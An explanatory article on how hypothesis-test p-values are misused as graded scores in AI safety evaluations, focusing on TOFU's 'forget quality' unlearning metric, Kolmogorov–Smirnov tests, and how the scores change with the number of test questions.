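# Hypothesis tests misused as graded scores in AI safety evaluations

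## What a hypothesis test tells an evaluator

A hypothesis test is a statistical procedure for judging whether chance alone could plausibly explain a pattern in data. An AI safety evaluator might use one to test whether a new model gives harmful answers less often than an old one, or whether a model that should have forgotten some private data still behaves differently from one that was never trained on it. The test usually produces a p-value, a number between 0 and 1. Some evaluations report the p-value as a score of how good the model is, while others pass or fail the model depending on whether the p-value is above or below a cut-off. Whether either practice makes sense depends on what the p-value measures.

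### One comparison, worked through

Suppose an evaluator tests two language models, A and B, on prompts that ask for harmful help. Each model gets its own random sample of 400 prompts from a large pool. Model A complies with 16 and model B with 8, so their observed failure rates are 4% and 2%. The counts depend partly on which prompts were drawn, so B may not be twice as safe as A.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the statement it tries to reject, usually that two groups or models do not differ. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same underlying failure rate. If they do, the best estimate of that shared rate is 24 failures in 800 prompts, or 3%, and the gap between the two observed rates would vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of

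√(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 2 points is 1.66 times as large. On a normal curve, a gap at least that large in either direction has a probability of 0.097. That is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold, of data at least as extreme as those observed.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, and that a small one does not show which assumption failed. The calculation above assumes that the prompts are independent, but real benchmarks often contain families of paraphrases. Kaur (2026) gives the standard correction in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the variance grows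 by a factor of 1.9, so 400 prompts carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The p-value also depends on the choice of formula. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the normal approximation, gives about 0.15 for the same counts.

To turn a p-value into a decision, the evaluator needs a significance level, the cut-off (often 0.05) below which they reject the null hypothesis. A result with a p-value below the cut-off is called "statistically significant". At 0.05, the comparison of A and B is not significant. The p-value and the cut-off come from two different schools, which modern practice mixes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Ronald Fisher regarded the p-value as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis in a single experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted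 a rule for acting, with a cut-off fixed beforehand, that would keep mistakes rare over many uses.

### Errors, power and the size of a difference

Such a rule can reject the null hypothesis when the models are the same (a Type I error, or false alarm) or fail to reject it when they differ (a Type II error, or miss). The significance level caps the false alarm rate at 5% but does not limit the miss rate. The miss rate depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists.

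In the running example, if the true failure rates are 4% and 2%, a test with 400 prompts per model finds a significant difference only about 38% of the time. Raising this power to 80% would take roughly 1,140 prompts per model. Power is even lower when failures are rarer. Kaur estimates that a test using HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 adversarial prompts, has 18.7% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power would need about 3,679 prompts per model. For a safety evaluator, missing a real difference is often the more serious mistake, and the conventional cut-off does not control how often it happens.

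Effect size is how large a difference is, measured in units that do not depend on the number of observations. For A and B it is 2 percentage points, or a ratio of two to one. The p-value depends on both the effect size and the amount of data. If the evaluator had used 1,600 prompts per model and counted 64 and 32 failures, the rates would still be 4% and 2%, but the p-value would fall from 0.097 to about 0.0009. With 400,000 prompts per model, failure rates of 3.1% and 3.0% would give a p-value of about 0.009, although hardly anyone would choose between two models because of a difference that small.

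A confidence interval shows the estimated difference and its uncertainty separately. A 95% confidence interval is produced by a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. It also contains roughly all the values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For A and B with 400 prompts each, the interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with model A failing far more often than B. With 1,600 prompts each, the interval narrows to 0.8 to 3.2 points. An evaluator learns much less from "p = 0.097" than from the interval, and there is some evidence that readers interpret the two differently. Lytsy and colleagues describe work with Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw test results, against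 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

### The p-value when two models are the same

If B is an exact copy of A and the evaluator repeats the whole comparison many times with fresh prompts, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, provided the test is correctly calibrated and its statistic varies continuously. Values close to 1 are no more likely than others, even though the match is perfect.

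The reason lies in the definition. A p-value of 0.3 means that the observed gap falls exactly at the edge of the top 30% of gaps that identical models would produce. Identical models produce a gap in their own top 30% in 30% of repetitions, so the p-value is 0.3 or less 30% of the time. The same argument works for any other number u between 0 and 1:

P(p-value ≤ u) = u if the null hypothesis holds.

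P-values are uniformly distributed when the hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. Lakens (2021) makes this point in *why p values should be interpreted as p*, and *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* (2019), an article written in defence of p-values, describes them as "pure uniform noise" under these conditions. Comparing a model with a perfect copy of itself therefore gives an average p-value of 0.5, and a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty. In ten independent comparisons between identical models, the highest p-value would average 0.91 and the lowest 0.09. Ranking the ten by p-value would reflect only chance, so in that sense 0.9 is no better a result than 0.3.

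Failure counts are whole numbers, so they allow only certain p-values, and the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis is only approximately flat. The blog post *Distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis for discrete data* (2025) reports 100,000 simulated comparisons for each of several settings. With ten observations per group, only 31 to 38 different p-values appeared, and the distribution was visibly uneven. It could stay uneven even with 1,000 per group. In the running example, two models with the same 3% failure rate would tie exactly in about 8% of runs, and each tie gives a p-value of 1. Even so, two models that match well can't be expected to get a high p-value.

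However, an evaluator does not know beforehand whether the models are the same, and when they differ, p-values cluster near zero. A high p-value is therefore more typical of matching models than of mismatched ones. With 400 prompts per model, a p-value near 0.9 is about four times as likely if the models are identical as if their true failure rates are 4% and 2%. For a p-value near 0.3, the ratio is only about 1.4, so 0.9 is somewhat better evidence of a match. With 1,600 prompts per model, the ratios are roughly 230 and 16. The evaluator cannot tell from the p-value alone which case applies because, as Lakens notes, the evidential value of a single p-value depends on the power of the test.

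### Why it is not the probability that the models are the same

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot be the probability that it is true. People very often make this mistake, reading a p-value of 0.097 as a 9.7% chance that the null hypothesis is true. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how common real differences are among the models that evaluators compare.

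Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 comparisons with 400 prompts per model. In half of them the two models are identical, and in the other half the true failure rates are 4% and 2%. The test rejects the null hypothesis for 25 of the 500 identical pairs and about 190 of the 500 pairs that differ, so about 12% of the significant results are false alarms. Of the 785 non-significant results, 310 (39%) come from pairs in which one model fails twice as often as the other. If only one pair in ten truly differs, the same test with the same cut-off produces false alarms in 54% of the significant results.

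The American Statistical Association issued a formal statement on p-values in 2016. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, report that drafting began with experts who disagreed intensely about much else, and that nothing in the statement is new. Four of its six principles apply directly to AI evaluation. A p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. It does not measure the size or importance of an effect. A fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. And nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Greenland and colleagues include the same misreadings among the 25 they reject, and add that any p-value below 1 implies that some hypothesis other than the null fits the data better, which for models A and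 B is a difference of 2 points.

Experts also make these mistakes. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. AI researchers probably wouldn't do much better.

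Greenland and colleagues accept the p-value as a continuous measure of how compatible the data are with the whole statistical model, from 0 (complete incompatibility) to 1 (perfect compatibility). A careful evaluator can defend this use. But compatibility with the data is a weaker claim than closeness between two models, because a small enough sample is compatible with almost any hypothesis.

### Unlearning and its reference model

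Much of the trouble with using p-values as scores comes from research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. Privacy law, copyright disputes and similar pressures create the demand for unlearning, and retraining a large model from scratch for each request would cost too much. The unlearned model should match a reference model (also called a retain model or retrained model), which is trained without the forget set.

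*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning formally. Training involves randomness, so a training procedure yields a distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same distribution as a model trained only on the remaining data. Large models can rarely meet that requirement, so most work aims at approximate unlearning, in which some distance between the two distributions must not exceed a tolerance, τ. Yoon and colleagues complain that many papers now use "unlearning" for other goals, such as training a model to refuse certain questions. Their definition is the relevant one here because it compares two distributions, and a hypothesis test is a natural way to make that comparison.

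### Three ways of using the result

Evaluators use test results in three ways that need separate treatment. In each case, they have a practical question, but the test computes the answer to a different one.

| Use | What the evaluator wants to know | What the test computes |
|---|---|---|
| The p-value as a graded score | How far apart are the models? | How often identical models would show a gap at least this large |
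| A non-significant result as a pass | Are the models close enough? | Whether this amount of data suffices to reject "no difference" |
| A significant result as a failure | Are the models too far apart? | Whether this amount of data suffices to reject "no difference" |

The best-known graded score is forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the reference model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *TOFU* as part of an unlearning benchmark, and papers from 2026 still use it as a score. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) says that a higher score indicates a model closer to the reference. *Nullify* (2026) reports scores of 0.96 and 0.58 on two forget sets and says that a perfect match sends the p-value to 1. That would be true if the two sets of measurements were identical, but two models that behave alike and are measured independently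 would score 0.58 or lower in 58% of runs. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) acknowledges that the score, being a p-value, is not directly comparable as a measure of forgetting strength, yet uses it to select the best settings for each method.

That last choice has a reasonable defence. If every model faces the same test with the same number of questions, a higher p-value always goes with a smaller observed gap, so both give the same ranking. But equal differences in p-value don't correspond to equal differences in the gap. *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* points out that, for a normally distributed statistic, moving from 0.01 to 0.10 corresponds to about one standard deviation, and moving from 0.90 to 0.99 to about a tenth of one. A leaderboard that treats both as a gain of 0.09 misstates how much the models improved.

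Counting a non-significant result as a pass is an older habit, also found in medicine. The same article discusses a study that compared kidney problems in infants who received ibuprofen with those in infants who received only acetaminophen. The estimated rate was 84% higher with ibuprofen, with a p-value of 0.25 and a 95% confidence interval from a 34% decrease to a 419% increase. The study's abstract concluded that the rates "were not different", but the data could not distinguish a protective drug from a dangerous one. The article warns that a large p-value is not a "safety signal". An AI evaluator who compares A with B on 400 prompts and reports "no significant difference" has much the same problem. To show that two models are close enough, the evaluator first has to set the largest acceptable gap, then reject the hypothesis that the true gap is larger, as in an equivalence test.

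Counting a significant result as a failure has the opposite problem, because with enough data a test can detect differences that nobody cares about. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) reports an example from unlearning. Its tests rejected models that had been retrained from scratch without the forget set, only because the retraining used a different batch size or half as many steps. The tests correctly detected a difference, but these models had never seen the data they were supposed to forget.

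## Forget quality, an unlearning score made from a p-value

Nobody knows exactly what a model trained on web text has read about a given person, so nobody can say how it would behave if it had read none of it. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by building TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) around fictitious people.

### The authors and the forget sets

GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs. The prompt specified details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' occupations, because an early version that left these details to GPT-4 produced mostly writers born in the 1970s whose book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the language models Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. Llama's overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording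 that runs from 0 to 1.

An unlearning method must make such a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (40, 200 or 400 questions). The method's computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining from scratch. The evaluator does retrain, however, fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors to make the reference model.

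Each unlearned model gets two scores. Model utility combines nine measurements of how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. It is a harmonic mean, so one very low measurement makes the whole score low. Forget quality is computed on the forget set in two steps.

### The truth ratio

The first step measures, for each question, how strongly a model prefers the right answer to wrong ones. Fine-tuning may have taught the model one exact sentence, so TOFU tests a paraphrase of the right answer instead. GPT-4 also wrote five wrong answers per question that keep the form of the sentence and change the fact. With length counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the truth ratio is

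truth ratio = [average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length).

The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. A ratio near 1 means the model gives right and wrong answers about the same probability, and a ratio well below 1 suggests it has learned the fact.

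One TOFU question is about which genre the author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased right answer is a sentence giving her primary literary genre as Historical Fiction, and a wrong answer is the same sentence with Romance instead. The per-token probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Model trained on her profile | Model that never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased right answer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
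| Five wrong answers | 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.48, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.52, 0.48, 0.40 |
| Average of the wrong answers | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Truth ratio | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Real values are similar. In *Nullify*, the truth ratios of a Llama-2-7B model trained on all the authors peak sharply near 0.56 to 0.58 on the forget questions, while those of the reference model centre on about 0.90. The per-token scale understates the preference for the right answer. If the answers are ten tokens long, a ratio of 0.60 means the model assigns the right answer about 165 times the probability of a typical wrong one.

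### From truth ratios to a score

With the 20-author forget set, the unlearned model and the reference model each yield 400 truth ratios. The second step compares the two sets with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS test). For every value x, the test finds the share of each model's truth ratios that are no larger than x. Plotted against x, these shares form a cumulative curve for each model, F_U for the unlearned model and F_R for the reference. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

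D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

If 45% of the unlearned model's truth ratios are 0.7 or less, compared with 20% of the reference model's, the gap at 0.7 is 0.25. D is the largest gap at any value, so it is at least 0.25. The null hypothesis is that both sets of ratios come from the same distribution. The test converts D into a p-value, which falls as D grows.

That p-value is the forget quality. Maini and colleagues read a high value as strong forgetting and a low one as a sign that the model still leaks private data. A Llama-2-7B model that has learned all the authors and forgotten none scores around 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author set. The reference model gets the maximum score of 1 because the test compares its truth ratios with themselves.

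### The case for the score

Forget quality follows directly from the goal of matching the reference model. An unlearned model can miss that goal by forgetting too little or by reacting too strongly. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents an unlearning method that chooses which layer to alter for each input, gives an example. One forget question asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi in 1975. The right answer is Hina Ameen, but the reference model, which was not trained on data about her, makes up another plausible name, Anaya Jehangir. A model that refuses to answer protects her privacy, but the refusal also reveals that the model was altered. A score that only rewarded low probabilities for the right answer would miss this.

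Results in *Oblivionis* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) show what can go wrong without a reference. The paper studies unlearning in models that several parties train together without sharing their data. Its main tables report the truth ratio on the forget set and count higher values as better. One of the highest values, 0.79, belongs to a model whose utility had fallen almost to zero. The retrained model, which had the right amount of knowledge, scored 0.64. TOFU's comparison would count a truth ratio above the reference as a departure from it, just like one below it.

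Maini and colleagues chose to test the truth ratio partly because dividing one probability by another removes some of the variation caused by random seeds. Two models trained without the forget set but with different seeds can assign quite different probabilities to the same answer. The truth ratio can also detect when a model has learned to avoid the original sentence but still gives the fact behind it a higher probability than false alternatives.

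Computing requirements were another consideration. A formal test of indistinguishability would compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, called for more than 500 copies of a model. Producing that many copies of a large language model is impractical, while TOFU needs only one unlearned model and one reference model.

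There is also a good reason to use the KS test. A t-test compares means and a Wilcoxon test compares something close to medians, so both can miss a difference in shape. Suppose nearly all the reference model's truth ratios are close to 0.9. The unlearned model still retains the answers to half of the questions, with ratios near 0.6, and has overcorrected on the other half, with ratios near 1.2. Both models average about 0.9, so a test of means finds no difference. But the largest gap between their cumulative curves is about 0.5, so the KS test easily rejects the null hypothesis.

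These are strong arguments for comparing an unlearned model with a reference, question by question, over the whole distribution of truth ratios. But the gap D already makes that comparison, and none of the arguments is a reason to convert D into a p-value and report that instead. The most natural defence of the conversion is that a reader can use a p-value, but not D alone, to judge whether a gap of, say, 0.1 is more than chance would produce. However, a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, which makes it a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten.

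Maini and colleagues list among the paper's limitations that the score only approximates indistinguishability. They pair it with model utility partly because a model that outputs nonsense can also score well.

### Results for the first four methods

The TOFU paper tried four simple unlearning methods, each for five passes over the forget set. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the correct answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while continuing to train on the data the model should retain. KL minimisation instead keeps the model's predictions on the retained data close to what they were before unlearning. Preference optimisation teaches the model to answer the forget questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure."

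On the smallest forget set, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. All scores were below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and at most 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. Maini and colleagues tried doubling the training to ten passes with Phi-1.5, but it did not help. On the two larger sets, some models achieved high forget quality, including with gradient ascent on the 10-author set, but they lost much of their utility. Some began to produce gibberish after only two passes. With gradient difference and preference optimisation, forget quality first rose while utility collapsed, then fell as utility recovered.

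The result for the smallest set is convincing because it relies on low p-values, which is how the test is meant to be used. With 40 questions per model, a p-value below 0.001 requires a gap of at least 0.45 between the cumulative curves, which is too large for the two models to be considered a match. A high p-value on the same 40 questions would have been much harder to interpret, yet the paper plots forget quality on a continuous axis where higher is always better. It also applies a 0.05 threshold, so it uses the same p-value both as a graded score and as a pass/fail test.

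### A measure of confidence?

In an appendix, the TOFU paper correctly defines the p-value as the smallest significance level at which the test would reject the null hypothesis. It then concludes that forget quality is "a measure of the confidence" that the two distributions are the same. If that were true, the score would rise as evidence of a match grew.

Suppose the truth ratios of two models follow the same distribution, and an evaluator compares them on 40 questions, then on 400, then on 4,000. The gap D shrinks towards zero, which should make the evaluator more confident that the models match. But the p-value is no more likely to be high with 4,000 questions than with 40, as in the comparison of model A with its exact copy. This holds exactly only when the two sets of truth ratios are independent, so it is an approximation for TOFU, which puts the same questions to both models. Very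 small samples also limit how low the p-value can go when the models differ. With three questions per model, it cannot fall below 0.1 even if the two sets of truth ratios do not overlap at all.

Approximate unlearning aims only to come close to retraining, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone runs the test. A score of 0.97 therefore cannot mean 97% confidence that the null hypothesis is true.

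TOFU is more careful in its main text, where it describes a high p-value as a failure to reject the null hypothesis. Later papers have interpreted the number in different ways. Zhang and colleagues copy the test's formulas but describe forget quality as the statistical confidence that the distributions are *different*, which reverses TOFU's reading. A low p-value is evidence of a difference, but by their description a high score would mean that unlearning had failed. Both descriptions treat the p-value as a degree of belief in a hypothesis, which is a common mistake.

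### Logarithms, composites and a missing reference

P-values for poorly unlearned models are often so small that a table shows them all as 0.00. Some papers report the logarithm of the p-value instead. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for FIUBench, a benchmark for models that process both images and text. FIUBench follows TOFU's plan, with 400 synthetic faces and 20 questions per face. Each face is paired with an invented address, health record and sometimes a criminal history.

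The logarithm of the p-value is in some ways a better score than the p-value itself. For large gaps, its size is roughly proportional to the square of D, so it still separates bad models from very bad ones. It also shrinks differences near the top of the scale, where chance dominates. The natural logarithms of 0.3 and 0.9 are −1.2 and −0.1, a small difference when other models score −20. But the logarithm's size also grows in proportion to the number of questions, so it is not a pure measure of distance either.

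Ma and colleagues then include the log p-value in a composite score. They rescale it so that the worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1 (min-max scaling), and give it half the weight. An attack that tries to detect whether the model saw the data in training gets 20%, and two measures of how often private keywords appear in the answers get 15% each. Combining several kinds of evidence is sensible, because the other measures can catch what the KS test misses. For example, on one model, LLaVA-Phi, preference optimisation has a better log p-value than gradient difference (−4.7 versus −5.8) but a worse attack score (64 versus 13, where lower is better and the reference model gets 12).

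But the rescaling makes each method's score depend on the worst result in the comparison. A log p-value of −5.8 becomes 0.73 if the worst is −21.7, as in the LLaVA-Phi results, and 0.52 if the worst is −12.0, as in the results for the other model tested. This score makes up half of the composite, so the same method's composite would differ by about 11 points out of 100.

The paper also describes the p-value as the probability that the observed difference is due to chance, a common mistake, and treats a log p-value below −5.0 as equivalent to a p-value below 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and the base-ten logarithm is about −1.3. The log p-value of −4.7 for preference optimisation therefore misses the paper's cut-off for a significant difference from the reference model, even though the p-value is below 0.01 with either logarithm.

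*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more practical objection to TOFU's score, that a developer who had a reference model would have no need to unlearn anything. Its alternative, DCUE, compares the unlearned model with the original open-source model the developer started from, using the probabilities each gives to the most important words of the right answers. Fine-tuning on the remaining data also changes those probabilities, so DCUE measures the gap on a separate set of questions that neither model has seen and subtracts it from the gap on the forget set. It sets any negative result to zero, then converts the corrected gap into a KS p-value.

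The subtraction removes much of the chance gap before DCUE computes the p-value, so the result is no longer a p-value in the strict sense, though it works better as a score for models that match well. Miao and colleagues require a good metric to give the reference model the highest possible score, and DCUE gives it between 0.90 and 1.00 in all six of their main settings. An ordinary p-value for two matching models would vary much more.

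For models that match badly, it still has the old problem. Miao and colleagues also rate each method by how many times larger its score is than that of the model before unlearning. On Llama-2-7B with the largest forget set, the best method, SimNPO, raised the score from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴², a factor of 688 million. Under the usual large-sample formula for the KS test, the gap between the distributions shrank by only about a tenth. They still correctly conclude that none of the methods came close to real unlearning.

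### Graded scores in 2026

In September 2026 Kim and colleagues reported forget quality on TOFU and on PISTOL, a benchmark built from invented business contracts. Their main table gives the mean and standard deviation of the p-value over three runs and prints the highest mean in bold. With Llama-3.1-8B and the 10-author forget set, TULIP scores 0.89 ± 0.13 and the next best method, LUNAR, scores 0.54 ± 0.41. LUNAR's standard deviation is so large that its runs must have produced very different p-values. The p-values for matched models would average roughly 0.5, so a mean of 0.54 is not by itself a sign of poor unlearning.

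In another comparison, from a single run on the same forget set, TULIP scores 0.997 and the best competing method, even when using TULIP's way of choosing layers, scores 0.545. Kim and colleagues describe this as a win "by a large margin". With 200 questions per model, the two p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.04 and 0.08 between each method's cumulative curve of truth ratios and the reference model's. TULIP's curve is closer, but identical models would show a gap of 0.08 or more in over half of all comparisons. By contrast, gradient difference without TULIP's changes scores 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ in the same table, which is overwhelming evidence that it did not match the reference model.

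*Nullify*, from October 2026, treats differences in the score the same way. The method doesn't change a model's weights. It shifts the model's internal activations during a question, in a direction associated with not knowing the answer. When its developers replaced that direction with a random one, forget quality on the 10-author set fell from 0.965 to 0.466, and they concluded that the change "halves forget quality". The gap between the curves had grown from about 0.05 to 0.085. On the 20-author set, they say that Nullify "dominates every baseline" because it raises forget quality from SimNPO's 0.45 to 0.58 while utility stays level. With 400 questions per model, that increase means the gap shrank from roughly 0.061 to 0.055, which is equivalent to two or three questions.

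## How the score changes with the number of test questions

TOFU's three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. Forget quality is a p-value, so the same gap between an unlearned model and its reference gets a different score on each set. A gap of 0.15 between the cumulative curves scores about 0.77 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400.

### From the gap to the score

The relation follows from a rule in TOFU's appendix. With n truth ratios from one model and m from the other, Maini and colleagues reject the null hypothesis at significance level α if

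D > √(½ ln(2/α)) × √((n + m) / (nm)).

Both models answer the same questions, so m = n and the last factor becomes √(2/n). Squaring both sides gives D² > ln(2/α)/n. The p-value is the smallest α at which the test still rejects, which is the α that makes the two sides equal:

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²).

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives the same approximation. The number of questions, n, multiplies the squared gap in the exponent, so doubling n squares p/2. For a gap of 0.15, p/2 is 0.011 with 200 questions and 0.00012 with 400.

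Readers can also use the formula to recover the gap D from a published score p and the number of questions n: D ≈ √(ln(2/p)/n). This approximation is accurate for scores below about 0.5.

A gap of 0.15 is realistic even for models that have nothing to forget. Maini and colleagues compared two reference models on the 40 questions that neither had seen in training. One model was trained without data on 2 of the authors, and the other without data on 20. The p-value was 0.7659, which corresponds to a gap of exactly 6 questions in 40, or 0.15.

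| | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a gap of 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.022 | 0.00024 |
| Largest gap that still passes at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| Median gap between identical models, measured independently | 0.175 | 0.08 | 0.058 |
| Score when the two sets of truth ratios do not overlap | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 10⁻²³⁹ |

With 40 questions, an unlearned model can be three times as far from its reference as with 400 and still pass, because chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer questions. Over half of all 40-question comparisons between identical models show a gap of 0.175 or more, so an observed gap of 0.15 (p = 0.77) is no evidence of a difference. With 400 questions, identical models would show a gap of 0.15 or more about once in 4,000 comparisons (p = 0.00024). These p-values correctly reflect how unusual the gap would be if the models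 were identical, but they don't measure how much the unlearned model has forgotten.

### Scores that move in steps

The gap between two curves with n points each can only be a whole number of questions divided by n. If h is the gap counted in questions, so that h = nD, the exact p-value is

p = 2 × [C(2n, n − h) − C(2n, n − 2h) + C(2n, n − 3h) − …] / C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum stops when the second number would become negative. For 6 questions in 40, this is 2 × (0.4098 − 0.0271 + 0.0003) = 0.766. The approximation gives 0.81, so the exact formula matters for small gaps.

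With 40 questions, gaps of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 questions give scores of 0.99, 0.92, 0.77, 0.58 and 0.40, and no values in between are possible. As the gap grows from 5 to 8, each extra question lowers the score by 0.15 to 0.19.

These steps appear in published results. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that checks whether a question resembles the material to be forgotten and, if so, rotates the model's internal activations away from that material. On the 2-author set, GUARD-IT scores 0.77 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which is the step for 6 questions, and 0.92 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which is the step for 5. A competing method, PDU, scores 0.58 with the larger model, which is the step for 7.

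Turani and colleagues set PDU's result aside because its output had become incoherent, which is a better reason than the score. On forget quality alone, PDU and GUARD-IT differ by two questions in 40 on the same model.

### The lowest possible score

If every truth ratio of one model is below every truth ratio of the other, then h = n and only the first term of the exact formula remains. It gives

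p = 2 / C(2n, n).

Under the null hypothesis, all C(2n, n) ways of dividing the pooled truth ratios into two groups of n are equally likely. Only two of them separate the groups completely, and complete separation gives the lowest possible score.

Turani and colleagues give 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ as this floor for 200 questions. In their results, gradient ascent reaches it on the 10-author set with both the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, whose utility had fallen to zero. Total failure on the 2-author set would score 2 × 10⁻²³, nearly a hundred orders of magnitude higher, although the gap is 1 in both cases.

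The difference matters most when a paper reports the logarithm of the p-value, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) does in base 10. Complete separation then scores about −23, −119 or −239, depending on the size of the forget set. A reader who compared the sets would think the same failure was ten times worse on the largest set than on the smallest.

### Comparisons between forget sets

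The clearest example is in the TOFU paper. Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all the authors and forgotten none with the reference models for the 2-author, 10-author and 20-author sets. The scores are 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, which correspond to gaps of 0.45, 0.405 and 0.38 under the exact formula. (The last score matches a gap of 114 in 300 but no possible gap in 400, so they apparently tested only 300 of the 400 questions.) The gap shrinks slightly as the forget set grows, while the score falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude.

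Maini and colleagues also tested the original Llama-2-7B, before any training on TOFU. This model has no information about the fictitious authors, and one of their sanity checks required it to get a high p-value against every reference model. Its p-values were 0.165, 0.030 and 0.003, which correspond to gaps of 0.25, 0.145 and 0.147. It passes the 0.05 threshold only on the 2-author set, where its gap is widest. They conclude that the test cannot distinguish this model from the reference models on the forget sets, but that is true of only one of the three comparisons.

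Turani and colleagues write that forget quality measures "detectability rather than magnitude", and that the test's power on a given forget set determines the score's scale. GUARD-IT's scores drop from 0.77 and 0.92 on the 2-author set to 0.0014 and 0.0043 on the 10-author set. Turani and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the fivefold increase in questions and partly to unlearning being harder on the larger set.

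For the 1-billion model, the gap went from 0.15 to 0.19. If it had stayed at 0.15, the larger sample alone would have lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.022, and the wider gap accounts for the rest of the drop. Even the widening may not be real, because a 40-question test measures the gap so roughly that the true gap could be the same on both sets. Measurements that don't depend on the number of forget questions give better evidence that forgetting more authors is harder. With gradient ascent, for example, the same model kept a utility of 0.59 after forgetting 2 authors and none after forgetting 10.

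Turani and colleagues add that all p-values decrease on the larger set, which isn't quite right. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.068 for one version of negative preference optimisation, a method that trains a model away from the answers it should forget. The method's gap had narrowed from 0.40 to 0.13, enough to outweigh the effect of the extra questions, although its utility fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

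Despite their warning, they describe GUARD-IT's scores on the 10-author set as "within two orders of magnitude of the threshold". A distance in orders of magnitude has no fixed meaning when the scale changes with the number of test questions. The two models have gaps of 0.19 and 0.175, and the limit for passing is 0.135.

When a method matches the reference well, its score can be lower on a larger forget set even though the gap is smaller. Block and colleagues present T3-Unlearning, which flattens a model's output probabilities and then adjusts them with a small classifier. Averaged over five runs, it scores 0.914 on the 10-author set and 0.671 on the 20-author set. Converted back to gaps, the averages are 0.055 and 0.052, so the gap is slightly smaller on the larger set.

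*Nullify* also scores 0.96 for 10 authors but 0.58 for 20, even though the steered model's truth ratios centre about 0.04 below the reference model's on both sets. A reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the method works much worse for 20 authors than for 10.

### Why a fixed cut-off is not a fixed standard

The formula also shows why large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. As n grows, D approaches the true gap. Unless that gap is zero, the exponent −nD² keeps falling and the p-value approaches zero. For a true gap of 0.02, which few people would care about, a typical p-value would be around 0.04 with 10,000 questions and 0.0000002 with 40,000.

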